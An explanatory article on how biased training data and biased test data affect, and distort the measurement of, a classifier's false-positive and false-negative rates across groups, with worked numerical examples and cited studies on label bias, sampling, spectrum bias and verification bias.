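# Biased training data, biased test data and the error rates of a classifier across groups

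## Error rates by group, and the data they are learned and measured on

A classifier is a program that sorts people or things into two classes, such as patients who probably have a disease and patients who probably don't. Every classifier makes mistakes, and it can make more of them for one group of people than for another. Developers build a classifier from one set of records, the training data, and an evaluator counts its mistakes on another, the test data. A fault in the training data can make the classifier worse for a group, while a fault in the test data makes the count unreliable without changing the classifier. If both sets have the same fault, a classifier can pass a fairness test and still be unfair in use.

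### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most classifiers compute a score for each person, and whoever runs the classifier picks a threshold that turns the score into a yes or a no. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, write this as Ŷ = 1 if R > t, where R is the score, t the threshold and Ŷ the prediction. They write the true outcome as Y.

"Positive" means only that a person has whatever the classifier looks for, whether that is good or bad. In medical screening, the classifier looks for a disease, so a false negative is a sick patient who is sent home. In the credit example that Hardt and colleagues use, it looks for people who will repay a loan, so a false negative is a borrower who would have repaid but is refused the loan.

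Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to flag patients for a follow-up scan for a disease. Patients who have the disease count as positive, and a year later the doctors know for certain who had it. The numbers are imaginary.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sick | 200 | 100 |
| Sick and flagged (true positives) | 160 | 70 |
| Sick and not flagged (false negatives) | 40 | 30 |
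| Healthy | 800 | 900 |
| Healthy and flagged (false positives) | 80 | 45 |
| Healthy and not flagged (true negatives) | 720 | 855 |
| False-positive rate | 80/800 = 10% | 45/900 = 5% |
| False-negative rate | 40/200 = 20% | 30/100 = 30% |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly negative people whom the classifier marks positive. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of truly positive people whom it marks negative. Many authors report the true-positive rate instead, which is one minus the FNR. For example, if the FNR is 20% for group A and 30% for group B, their true-positive rates are 80% and 70%.

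The FPR is the share of healthy patients who are flagged. It is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which in group A is 80 of 240, or a third. Overall accuracy can also mislead. It is higher in group B (92.5%) than in group A (88%), even though a sick patient in group B is 1.5 times as likely to go home without a scan.

Lowering the threshold t catches more sick patients but also flags more healthy ones. The hospital could lower it for group B alone. Hardt and colleagues correct classifiers in roughly this way, setting a separate threshold for each group and sometimes adding a random element. But if the scores separate sick from healthy patients less sharply in group B, lowering its threshold enough to bring its FNR down to 20% may push its FPR above 10%. A difference in error rates between groups can come from where the threshold falls, how good the scores are, or both.

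### Equalized odds and equal opportunity

The same paper is the source of the two fairness criteria that matter most for error rates. A classifier satisfies equalized odds if its prediction is independent of group once the true outcome is fixed. With two outcomes and two groups, that means

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | group A, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | group B, Y = y), for both y = 0 and y = 1.

The line for y = 0 requires equal false-positive rates, and the line for y = 1 requires equal true-positive rates and therefore equal FNRs. Equal opportunity is a weaker criterion that keeps only the line for y = 1. The hospital's classifier fails both criteria. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, combine the two differences into one number by taking the larger absolute difference, which is 10 percentage points for the table.

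A classifier that is always right satisfies both criteria, but it can violate demographic parity, an older rule that requires the classifier to mark the same share of each group positive. In the example, 20% of group A and 10% of group B are sick, so a perfect classifier would flag those shares and break the rule.

To check equalized odds, an evaluator needs to know each person's group, prediction and true outcome. Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside and assume that the joint distribution of the three is known, which is reasonable for a paper about definitions. In practice, somebody has to supply a list of people and their recorded outcomes, and either can be wrong.

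### Three sets of people and two gaps

Three sets of people are involved, and they may differ from one another. The classifier learns from the records of the people in the training data. The evaluator counts its errors on the people in the test data. The target population is everyone on whom the classifier will be used. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) calls this last set the "use population" and points out that it may not resemble the people in the developer's data.

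A label is the recorded outcome for one person. The true gap is the difference between two groups' error rates in the target population, measured against correct labels. If the table covered the hospital's whole target population, the true gap in FNR would be 10 points, to group B's disadvantage. The measured gap is the difference an evaluator computes on a particular test set, using the labels recorded there. Fairness reports contain measured gaps. Almost nobody can observe a true gap, since that would require correct outcomes for everyone the classifier will ever judge.

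A group's measured error rate can differ from its true error rate by chance. A larger test set makes such differences smaller, but it doesn't fix a test set that has the wrong people or wrong labels. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* advises establishing whether an observed difference between groups is real before trying to remedy it. It also warns that label errors that differ by group are "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data". If one group has fewer recorded diagnoses, the records alone cannot show whether that group is healthier or its doctors missed more disease.

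So the question has two halves: bias in the training data changes the model, and with it the true gap, while bias in the test data changes the measurement, and with it only the measured gap. (Developers who use test results to choose between models blur the line, because a faulty measurement then influences which model they deploy.)

### Five ways data can be biased

"Biased data" covers several faults with different effects and remedies. Four of the five described below concern which people are in the data, and the fifth, label bias, concerns what somebody recorded about them.

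Group under-representation means that a group has too few records, but those present are typical of it. For example, a hospital network might digitize every paper file from one district but only a random tenth of the files from another. The database would then hold few patients from the second district, but they would resemble the rest of that district's patients. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, describe under-representation with one number, the share of the disadvantaged group's records that stays in the training data. A group can also be scarce even when the sampling is sound. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, give the example of pregnant people, who might make up 5% of adults aged 18 to 40. Even a perfectly representative sample of those adults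 would include few pregnant people, leaving a model little data about them to learn from.

With label-dependent sampling, positives and negatives from the same group enter the data at different rates, but selection within each label is random. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal may be an example. The tax administration used a model to choose which parents to audit, with fraud as the positive label. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) note that the data behind the model relied heavily on tips from citizens. If people were more likely to report a foreign parent who cheated than a Dutch one, foreign cheats would be over-represented in the data and Dutch cheats under-represented. Favier and colleagues consider this plausible but not established. Their formal version makes the strong assumption that, given a person's group and true outcome, no other characteristic affects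 whether the person enters the data.

That condition does not hold under feature-dependent selection. Whether people enter the data depends on their characteristics, so those present are not typical of their group. Legast and colleagues give the example of job applications. In male-dominated fields, women with weaker qualifications are less likely to apply than men with the same qualifications, so the women in an employer's files are better qualified, on average, than the women who might have applied. In real data, this problem often occurs together with label-dependent sampling. Legast and colleagues simulate feature-dependent selection by removing mostly low scorers from the disadvantaged group. A pass mark on the same score determines the label, so most of the people they remove are people who failed.

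Selective labels arise when the outcome is recorded only for people whom an earlier decision let through. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this for bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the problem at a company that made very small loans. The company could easily check the model when it would have refused someone the human loan officer had approved, because it knew whether that borrower repaid. But if the model would have approved someone the officer had refused, there was no loan and therefore no repayment record. Refused applicants may still be in the files, with their income and employment, but they are missing from any count of errors.

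Label bias means that the recorded labels are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) gives the example of school grades, where two pupils have the same potential but the one from the favored group gets the higher grade. No pupils are missing from the data in this example, but the grades misrepresent their potential. Errors that affect all groups alike are noise rather than label bias.

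Researchers who model label bias make different assumptions about which people get wrong labels. Favier and colleagues let each label flip with a probability that depends only on the person's group and true outcome. Ceccon and colleagues flip only positive labels in the disadvantaged group, turning a fraction of them negative. Legast and colleagues subtract a penalty from the disadvantaged group's scores, add random noise and then apply the pass mark, so a small penalty mostly fails people who had barely passed. The first two assumptions make a brilliant student as likely to lose a pass as a borderline one in the same group, whereas the third concentrates the errors near the pass mark, where the classifier has to separate passes from fails.

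### Why a random split does not help

Developers usually divide one dataset at random into training and test data instead of collecting test data separately. In Suresh and Guttag's loan example, a dataset of 1,000 people is split into 600 records for training, 100 for choosing between versions of the model and 300 for the final test. Developers hold records back because a model can memorize the ones it was trained on, and they can detect this only by testing it on records it hasn't seen.

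Splitting a database at random makes the training and test data alike, apart from chance differences, so they share the same faults. If one patient in twenty in the database belongs to group B, so does about one in twenty in the test data. If doctors missed the disease in a third of group B's sick patients, about a third of group B's sick patients in the test data are labelled "healthy". If a bank never found out whether refused applicants would have repaid, those outcomes will be missing from the test data however the bank splits its files.

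Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, notes that learning methods commonly assume the training examples are drawn at random from the same distribution as the cases the model will have to predict. A random split gives the training and test data the same distribution, but that distribution may still differ from the target population's. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, write that test data "must match the actual target population", but describe testing on a random subset of the same pool as the common practice.

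An experimenter who adds bias to a dataset on purpose can keep it out of the test data. Ceccon and colleagues do this by splitting the data first and then adding bias only to the training set. A hospital or bank whose records are already biased has no clean data to set aside for testing.

### How the two biases came apart

In a 2019 paper, Suresh and Guttag argued that phrases such as "training data bias" were too broad to be useful. They imagined two colleagues. One has a smile detector that misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's, and collecting more pictures of women improves it. The other has a model that rates female job candidates too low. Collecting more records of women doesn't improve this model, because its labels are human ratings that are biased against women, and the new records have the same bias.

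They sorted the sources of harm into six categories, and the 2021 version added a seventh. Representation bias is a sample that leaves some part of the population thin, and it takes in most of the faults in who is present. Measurement bias arises when a recorded feature or label is a poor stand-in for the thing itself, or a worse stand-in for one group, as when a diagnosis stands in for a disease. Evaluation bias occurs when the data used to judge a model do not represent the people it will serve. The remaining four lie mostly outside the sampling and recording of data:

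- historical bias, where accurate data reflect an unjust world
- aggregation bias, where one model covers groups that need different ones
- learning bias, the late addition, where choices such as the training objective widen the differences
- deployment bias, where people use a system for something other than its purpose

Giving evaluation its own category separates problems with the measurement from problems with the model. Suresh and Guttag illustrated this with commercial face-analysis programs that did badly on dark-skinned women. The likely cause was a shortage of such faces in the training data, but the standard test collections also had too few of them, so a program could do badly on these women with little effect on its overall score.

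According to Ceccon and colleagues, the ISO, the international standards body, counts a property of data as a bias if leaving it uncorrected would make an AI system work less well for some groups than for others. Read strictly, this definition leaves out an unbalanced test set, which need not change how the system performs for anyone.

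## Theory of biased training data and the errors a classifier really makes

Suppose an evaluator has a perfect test set, meaning a large random sample of the target population with every label correct, so that the measured gap equals the true gap. Suppose also that the learning method is ideal and, unless stated otherwise, has unlimited training records. These assumptions remove only part of the problem. Jones and Glocker (2025) point out in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that even a model with no errors on its biased training data would reflect that bias.

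### Two groups with identical scores

Suppose two groups, A and B, are the same size, and half the people in each are truly positive. The classifier uses a score x. In both groups, x is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 1 for positives and −1 for negatives. The two distributions overlap, so any threshold on x (the "cut") misclassifies some people.

The odds that a person with a given score is positive are the number of positives with that score divided by the number of negatives. For these curves the logarithm of the odds is a straight line:

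log-odds = 2x + log(number of positives ÷ number of negatives)

The last term describes the group as a whole. When the group has equal numbers of positives and negatives, the term is log 1, which is zero. A classifier makes the fewest mistakes if it marks people positive when the odds are better than even, which means when the log-odds are above zero, so the best cut is x = 0. This cut is one standard deviation from the centre of each curve, and 15.9% of a bell curve lies more than one standard deviation from the centre on a given side. Both groups therefore have an FPR and an FNR of 15.9%, and equalized odds holds exactly.

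### When one group loses positives

Now let only a random quarter of group B's positives reach the training data, along with all of B's negatives and everyone in group A. This is label-dependent sampling. At every score, B has a quarter as many positives per negative as it should, so for group B the model learns

log-odds = 2x + log(1/4) = 2x − 1.39

This reaches zero at x = 0.69 instead of 0. In the real population, 37.9% of B's positives score below 0.69, and only 4.5% of its negatives score above it. Both error rates are still 15.9% for group A.

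The two error rates move in opposite directions because only the cut has changed, and a higher cut produces fewer false alarms and more misses. If the data had lost three quarters of B's negatives instead, the cut would have fallen to −0.69, giving an FPR of 37.9% and an FNR of 4.5%. In the Dutch benefits case, if citizens' tips did over-represent foreign parents who cheated, the cut for foreign parents would have fallen in the same way, and more innocent foreign parents would have faced an audit.

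*On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn, 2023) uses a general version of this model, in which a group's positives stay in the data with probability β_pos and its negatives with probability β_neg. In the bell-curve example, this puts the cut at −½ log(β_pos/β_neg). The cut depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so if both are a tenth, B keeps only about a tenth of its records but its cut stays at 0.

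The rule also holds when scores don't follow bell curves. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved that if the mix of positives and negatives changes while the people within each class stay typical of it, everyone's odds of being positive are multiplied by the same factor, which is the new ratio of positives to negatives divided by the old one. For a member of B with a score of 0.69, the biased model gives a probability of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying by 4 reverses the change and recovers the true odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. So the classifier marks members of A positive once their chance of being positive passes 50%, but members of B only once it passes 80%.

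Logistic regression models the log-odds as a constant plus a weighted sum of a person's features, and label-dependent sampling distorts only the constant. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommend sampling this way on purpose. In their data on pairs of countries since the Second World War, only 1,042 of 303,814 records show a pair at war, so a researcher can save effort by keeping all of those and a small random share of the rest. The researcher then corrects the fitted constant by subtracting

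log[ (1 − τ)/τ × ȳ/(1 − ȳ) ]

where τ is the true share of positives and ȳ is their share in the sample. For group B, τ is 0.5 and ȳ is 0.2, so the expression equals log(1/4), and subtracting it puts the cut back at 0. In this example, counting each remaining positive four times as heavily as each negative would also work. Either way, the researcher has to know τ. Historians can count wars, but a tax office that finds cheats through tips can't count the ones nobody reported.

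King and Zeng also warn about samples that look label-dependent but aren't. Their example compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who don't have the disease. The patients also differ from the other Americans in having sought care and found the right specialist, so correcting the constant isn't enough.

The model trained on B's depleted data is the same as a correct model for a group in which only a fifth of people really are positive. For that group, 0.69 would be the best cut, with the same FNR and FPR. Groups can therefore have unequal error rates even when the data has no faults. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which half of group A and 30% of group B are positive, the probability score is accurate, and the threshold is 0.50 for everyone. The FPR is 26.7% in A and 9.3% in B, while the FNR is 28.2%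 in A and 52.6% in B. Lowering B's threshold to 0.30 brings both of its rates to about 27%, close to A's.

### When positives have the wrong label

To model label bias, we return to the full data and give a random 40% of B's positives a negative label. A member of B who is positive with probability p then has a positive label with probability 0.6p. The model marks people in B positive when 0.6p exceeds one half, which requires p to exceed 5/6, or true odds of 5 to 1. Since the true log-odds are 2x, the cutoff for x is half of log 5, or 0.80. B's FNR becomes 42.3% and its FPR 3.6%.

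Mislabelling positives raises the FNR more than leaving them out of the data. If the same 40% of positives were missing, the cut would move only to 0.26, for an FNR of 22.8%. Mislabelling has a larger effect because each error both removes a positive and adds a negative at that person's score. If half or more of B's positives are mislabelled, the classifier marks nobody in B positive and the FNR is 100%. This is because the probability of a positive label can't exceed the share of positives labelled correctly, so no score makes a positive label more likely than a negative one.

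Lower thresholds reduce the harm from mislabelling. If a hospital flags everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, mislabelling 40% of group B's positives raises B's false negative rate from 4.5% to 8.9%.

In all these cases the scores still rank B's members correctly. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on gamma-ray astronomy, shows more generally that a model can learn the right ranking from partly wrong labels if the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. The only difficulty is where to put the threshold, and a developer could correct that with an estimate of how many labels are wrong. This doesn't work if the wrong labels are concentrated among particular people, as in Legast and colleagues' simulation, where most of them belong to students near the pass mark.

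### When the model cannot tell the groups apart

So far the model has had a separate cutoff for each group. If its only input is the score, it has to learn one cutoff from everyone's records, so bias in one group's records also affects the other group's errors. The table gives the results for two groups of equal size.

| Fault in B's training data | Can the model tell the groups apart? | Group A: FPR, FNR | Group B: FPR, FNR |
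|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes or no | 15.9%, 15.9% | 15.9%, 15.9% |
| Three quarters of positives missing | Yes | 15.9%, 15.9% | 4.5%, 37.9% |
| Three quarters of positives missing | No | 10.8%, 22.2% | 10.8%, 22.2% |
| 40% of positives labelled negative | Yes | 15.9%, 15.9% | 3.6%, 42.3% |
| 40% of positives labelled negative | No | 10.5%, 22.8% | 10.5%, 22.8% |

In this example, a classifier that can't tell the groups apart satisfies equalized odds, but it misses more positives in both groups than it would if the training labels were correct. A fairness test wouldn't detect that, even on perfect test data. The harm to each person also depends on the size of group B. If B were a tenth of the population, mislabelling 40% of its positives would raise the FNR in both groups only from 15.9% to 16.9%, because A's correct labels would outweigh B's wrong ones.

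Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, derive both outcomes from one formula. For an image x, label y and group a,

P(y | x) = sum over groups of P(y | x, a) × P(a | x)

The model's prediction is thus an average of what it would predict for each group, weighted by how likely the image is to come from that group. When the image makes the group clear, one weight is close to 1 and the model effectively has a separate rule for each group. If images carry no information about the group, the weights are the same for every image, so the model applies the same mixture of the groups' rules to everyone.

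Leaving a person's group out of the inputs may make no difference, since other features can reveal it. Jones and colleagues measured how well a model could identify the group using AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other (0.5 is guessing). For a patient's sex, the AUC was 0.99 on one set of chest X-rays but only 0.64 on photographs of the retina. The same labelling error could therefore harm one sex in an X-ray classifier but have its effect spread across both in a retinal one.

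An experiment on mammograms, with dense breast tissue as the positive class, fits the theory. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) mislabelled 30% of the patients in one dense category, but only on images from one manufacturer's scanners, which a model could identify perfectly. Measured against correct labels, the FNR for that manufacturer's images rose from 7.7% to 25.0% and the FPR fell from 6.9% to 1.3%. When they mislabelled the same share of that category in a random third of all the images, which a model could not tell from the rest, the FNR for that third rose only from 8.4% to 9.0%.

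### Fairness criteria under flipped labels

Developers can also require equal error rates during training. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) examines which requirements still hold on the true labels when some of the disadvantaged group's positives are mislabeled as negative. In its model, a firm accepts or rejects people based on a score, and "qualified" is the positive class. Without a fairness requirement, the wrong labels raise the cutoff for the disadvantaged group and don't change the other group's, as in the bell-curve example.

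Under this kind of label bias, a rule that equalizes true-positive rates in the biased data also equalizes them in reality if the errors are random, because the people still labelled positive are then typical of all positives. The bias also doesn't affect whether a rule accepts the same share of each group, since checking that requires no labels. But equalizing false-positive rates in the biased data doesn't equalize the actual rates, because some of the people labelled negative are really positive. In the bell-curve example, a cut at 0 gives both groups an actual false-positive rate of 15.9%, but 35.4% of the members of B labelled negative score above it. To equalize the recorded rates, a developer would have to set a higher cut for B than for A, which would make the actual rates unequal.

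Even the criteria that survive don't undo the harm from biased training data, because the cut rises for both groups. In the example, requiring equal true-positive rates gives both groups a cut of 0.26 and an FNR of 22.8%, the same as when the model can't distinguish the groups.

Liao and Naghizadeh tested this on FICO credit scores. They took the recorded repayment rates as the truth, lowered those of black borrowers in the training data, and applied the resulting rules to the original data. Under the equal-FPR requirement, the true gap in FPR grew from less than 1 percentage point to about 4. With no fairness requirement, the most profitable rule excluded black applicants entirely even at fairly low levels of bias. If the labelling error instead gives positive labels to unqualified members of the advantaged group, a rule that equalises FPR on the biased data also equalises it on the true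 labels, but this generally doesn't hold for true-positive rates.

### When one group has too few records

Under-representing a group leaves its ratio of positives to negatives unchanged, so it doesn't shift the log-odds. If the training data includes only a random one in a hundred of B's records, the best cut for B is still 0, but it is harder to find.

Suppose a developer has ten positives and ten negatives from B and puts B's cut halfway between their average scores. The cut will typically land about 0.22 above or below the ideal 0. One such training set might give B an FNR of 11%, and another might give it 22%. Averaged over many training sets, both error rates are 16.5%, barely worse than the ideal 15.9%, so most of the harm is that B's error rates are unpredictable. The exception is when positives are rare. King and Zeng show that logistic regression on a small sample then underestimates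 the chance of a positive on average, which leads to more misses.

If both groups need the same cut, the developer can avoid much of this noise by pooling the records, so that A's records help to place B's cut. Pooling stops working if the groups need different cuts. If B's scores are all one point higher, with positives centred on 2 and negatives on 0, B's best cut is 1, which would give the same 15.9% for both errors as before. But if the model has one cut for everyone and almost all the records come from A, the cut will be near 0. B's FPR is then close to 50%, because half of its negatives score above 0, and its FNR is about 2.3%. This is Suresh and Guttag's aggregation bias, made worse by under-representation.

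Collecting more records from B moves the shared cut, but the two groups' error rates still differ. When B makes up a tenth of the data, its FPR is still 47%. When B makes up half, the cut is 0.5, and B has an FPR of 30.9% and an FNR of 6.7%, while A has an FPR of 6.7% and an FNR of 30.9%. The remedy is to let the model use group membership, or a feature that explains the one-point difference, so that each group can have its own cut.

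### When selection depends on features

Feature-dependent selection can make a dataset look very unrepresentative without doing any harm. If, with the original curves, nine in ten members of B with scores below 0 never enter the training data, whether positive or negative, then positives make up 78% of B's records, compared with half of the real group. But the best cut remains 0, because the data have lost positives and negatives in the same proportion at each score below 0, so the odds at that score are still right.

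Zadrozny states the condition formally as P(s = 1 | x, y) = P(s = 1 | x), where s = 1 means that a person is selected. This means that once the features x are known, selection does not depend on the outcome y. It follows that P(y | x, s = 1) = P(y | x). A model that estimates P(y | x) directly, and is flexible enough to fit it, will get it right with enough data.

This requires that every kind of person have some chance of selection, and that the model include every feature that affected both selection and the outcome. For example, loan officers may rely on impressions from interviews that are not available to the model. If those impressions help predict repayment, approved borrowers are more likely to repay than refused applicants with the same income, and the second condition fails.

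A method that is too simple can go wrong even when the condition holds. Placing the cut halfway between the average positive score and the average negative score works on the full population, where the cut is 0. After the selection above, B's average positive score rises from 1 to 1.25 and its average negative score from −1 to −0.10. The halfway cut is then 0.58, which gives B an FNR of 33.6% and an FPR of 5.8%. The halfway rule relies on complete bell curves, and selection has removed most of their lower parts. Similarly, a straight line fitted to a curved relationship will be most accurate in the range with the most records, and selection changes which range that is.

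Zadrozny tested several methods on Adult, a dataset of US census records used to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. People under 30 were nine times as likely as older people to enter the training data, while the test data kept the original mix of ages. With logistic regression, the extra errors from selection shrank as the training set grew. With naive Bayes, a simple method that treats features as independent within each class, the error rate rose as the biased training set grew. A support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates the classes, improved with more data, but the extra errors from selection remained. Decision trees did well, contrary to Zadrozny's analysis. These were overall error rates, so they don't show how the extra errors were split between the age groups.

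### Which gaps more data can close

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's error rate into three parts:

- Noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the available features. In the bell-curve example, it is 15.9%.
- Bias, in a narrower statistical sense than elsewhere, is the error that arises because the typical trained model differs from the best rule. A shared cut that suits only A causes this kind of error in B.
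- Variance is the error that arises because a model trained on one sample differs from the typical one, as when a developer sets B's cut from twenty records.

Chen and colleagues prove that this works for FPR and FNR as well as for overall error. A gap between two groups is therefore the difference in noise, plus the difference in bias, plus the difference in variance. (Variance can be negative. If the typical model is wrong about someone, a model that disagrees with it is right.)

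More records reduce variance, but reducing bias requires a model that fits both groups better, and reducing noise requires new features. This analysis assumes that the extra records come from the target population, and Chen and colleagues leave out biased labels. More data from a faulty source makes the estimate of the cut more precise, but the cut is still in the wrong place. With unlimited records, a model would learn the cuts of 0.69 and 0.80 derived above.

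Chen and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on the Adult data without using gender as an input. It missed 44.8% of the women who earned over $50,000 and 38.8% of the men (its FNR for each group). Its FPR was 3.3% for women and 11.1% for men. The gap in FNR fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. Extrapolating from these results, they estimated that unlimited data would leave gaps of about 4 points in FNR and 8 points in FPR. By that estimate, more records would narrow the FNR gap somewhat but not the FPR gap, although they caution that such limits are hard to estimate from samples of practical size.

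It is hard to say what causes the rest. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes that researchers often can't estimate noise or bias directly, because that requires the best possible classifier, which they don't have. More misses and fewer false alarms for women are to be expected when a smaller share of women than men are positive, and in figures from Ceccon and colleagues, 11% of women and 31% of men earn over $50,000. Missing or mislabelled positives among women would produce the same pattern.

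Chen and colleagues suggest looking for the people among whom the gap is widest. Among executives and managers, the random forest missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In other occupations, the figures were 54.3% and 46.1%. The gap may be wider among managers because the recorded features explain their pay better for men than for women. If so, more detailed job categories could narrow it.

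## Theory of biased test data and the errors an evaluator measures

Suppose the classifier is already trained and only the test data are biased. In the bell-curve example, the classifier uses a cutoff of 0 for both groups, so each has an FPR and an FNR of 15.9% in the target population. The true gap is zero, so any gap an evaluator measures comes from the test set.

### Missing people who resemble the rest

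The FNR is a share of the positives and the FPR is a share of the negatives, so neither depends on the ratio of positives to negatives. If the test set includes all of B's negatives but only a random quarter of B's positives, about 15.9% of those positives still score below 0, and about 15.9% of the negatives still score above 0. The evaluator correctly finds no gap between the groups. The same label-dependent sampling raised B's true FNR to 37.9% when it affected the training data.

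Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that a rule that applies a threshold to a score still satisfies equalized odds after the share of positives changes, even if it changes by a different amount in each group. Their example is a hospital whose model satisfied equalized odds on data from 2019, after which the disease became more common in one group. They assume that people in the same group with the same true outcome have the same mix of features before and after the change. Since a person's score depends only on features and group, the distribution of scores within each group and outcome also stays the same, and so do the error rates at any threshold.

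Precision, the share of flagged people who are really positive, does change. Asiaee and Aryan write it as

precision = π × TPR ÷ [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

where π is the group's share of positives and TPR is the true-positive rate. When half of B is positive, precision is 84%. With three quarters of B's positives missing, π is 0.2 and precision falls to 57%. The share of B that the classifier flags falls as well, from 50% to 30%. An evaluator who compared precision or flagging rates on this test set would report a difference between A and B that doesn't exist in the target population.

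Legast and colleagues scored the same models on clean and biased versions of their test sets. One of their biases removes people at random from the disadvantaged group's positives and the other group's negatives, which in theory shouldn't affect equalized odds. The measured difference in equalized odds still changed, but less than accuracy or demographic parity did. Chance may explain much of this change. Their smallest full dataset covers 649 students on a Portuguese course. Each test set has about 130 students, including about ten girls who failed, so removing 90% of those girls leaves about one on whom to measure an error rate.

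Under-representation has the same effect. If B has only 25 positives in the test set and the classifier misses 4 of them, the measured FNR is 16%, with a usual 95% margin of about ±14 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.16 × 0.84 ÷ 25)). The Wilson interval, which suits small counts better, runs from 6% to 35%. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, uses Wilson intervals for rates like this one. With an interval this wide, the classifier could miss B's positives less than half as often as A's or more than twice as often. Halving the margin takes four times as many positives.

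Chance errors don't cancel out when evaluators report only the size of a gap, not its direction. With 25 positives from B and a very large number from A, a perfectly fair classifier would show an FNR gap of about 6 points on average. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) cites surveys that found that ignoring this uncertainty causes false alarms about bias and missed harms. The *meval* toolbox lets users set a minimum group size, which keeps the noisiest figures out of a report but leaves the smallest groups unexamined.

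### When the test cases are too easy

Measured error rates are wrong if the positives in the test set are unlike other positives. Suppose B's test records come from a specialist ward that admits only severe cases, and the positives' scores are centred on 2 instead of 1. The cut at 0 is then two standard deviations below the centre, so the measured FNR for B is 2.3%. A's is still 15.9%, so the classifier appears to favour B by almost 14 percentage points. If B's test positives were mostly mild cases centred on 0, its measured FNR would be 50%. Unusually healthy negatives would lower the measured FPR in the same way.

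Medical researchers call this spectrum bias. According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Ransohoff and Feinstein first described it in 1978, when they noted that studies with too narrow a range of patients could misrepresent how a test performs in practice. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* took antibody results from a random sample of a population and deleted everyone with a borderline result on the reference test, to imitate a study of clear-cut cases. This removed 241 of 856 people.

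*The spectrum effect* uses the word "effect" rather than "bias" because tests do perform differently in different kinds of patients. In a fairness audit, if B's patients in the target population tend to have milder disease than A's, the classifier misses more of them, and the gap is real. Differences in severity cause a measurement error only if the test set has a different mix of mild and severe cases from the target population.

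The same paper also limits how far an evaluator can rely on Asiaee and Aryan's theorem. Many diseases lie on a continuum, and a classifier's error rates for such a disease usually vary with how common it is. For example, a hospital that starts screening more widely may find more cases, and the extra ones may be milder. The theorem's condition then fails, because the mix of positive cases has changed as well as their number. The condition holds if somebody has removed records from an archive at random within each label. An evaluator can't tell which of these has happened from an unusual share of positives alone.

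### When doctors check mostly the flagged patients

Removing nine in ten of B's members with scores below 0, whether positive or negative, did no harm in the training data, but in a test set it gives the fair classifier a measured FPR of 65.4% and a measured FNR of 1.9% for B. Everyone scoring below 0 is either a false negative or a true negative, and removing most of both lowers the measured FNR and raises the measured FPR.

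Label-dependent sampling preserves the distribution of scores within each outcome, which determines FPR and FNR, but distorts the odds of being positive at each score, which the classifier has to learn. Score-dependent selection does the opposite, preserving these odds but distorting the distribution of scores within each outcome.

Ordinary hospital practice is close to selection by score, because hospitals send flagged patients for a definitive test, such as a biopsy, and send most of the others home. Suppose a hospital has 100 positive and 900 negative patients in some group, and its classifier flags 50 of the positives and 90 of the negatives. Doctors test everyone it flags but only a random tenth of the rest.

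| | Flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged, but checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Negative | 90 | 810 | 81 |

The true FNR is 50% and the true FPR is 10%. An evaluator who counts only checked patients finds 5 misses among 55 positives, an FNR of 9%, and 90 false alarms among 171 negatives, an FPR of 53%. This distortion, called verification bias, makes the classifier seem much better at catching sick patients than it is, and much worse at avoiding false alarms. Precision is 50 out of 140 either way. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* confirms that precision is unaffected whenever the classifier's result alone determines who gets checked.

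Verification bias can create a gap in measured error rates between groups that the classifier treats identically. Suppose the table describes group B, and group A has the same patients and the same flags, but doctors check half of A's unflagged patients. A's measured FNR is then 33%, while B's is 9%. B appears to have fewer missed cases because doctors checked a smaller share of its unflagged patients.

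Begg and Greenes devised the standard correction. The evaluator takes the share of positives among the checked patients with a given result and applies it to everyone with that result. In the table, 5 of the 86 checked patients in the unflagged group were positive. Applying that share to all 860 unflagged patients gives 50 missed positives. As a formula,

corrected FNR = n₀q₀ ÷ (n₀q₀ + n₁q₁)

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged patients, and q₁ and q₀ are the shares of positives among those whom doctors checked. Here it gives 50 ÷ (50 + 50), the true rate of 50%. The remaining 810 unflagged patients count as negatives, so the corrected FPR is 90 ÷ 900, or 10%.

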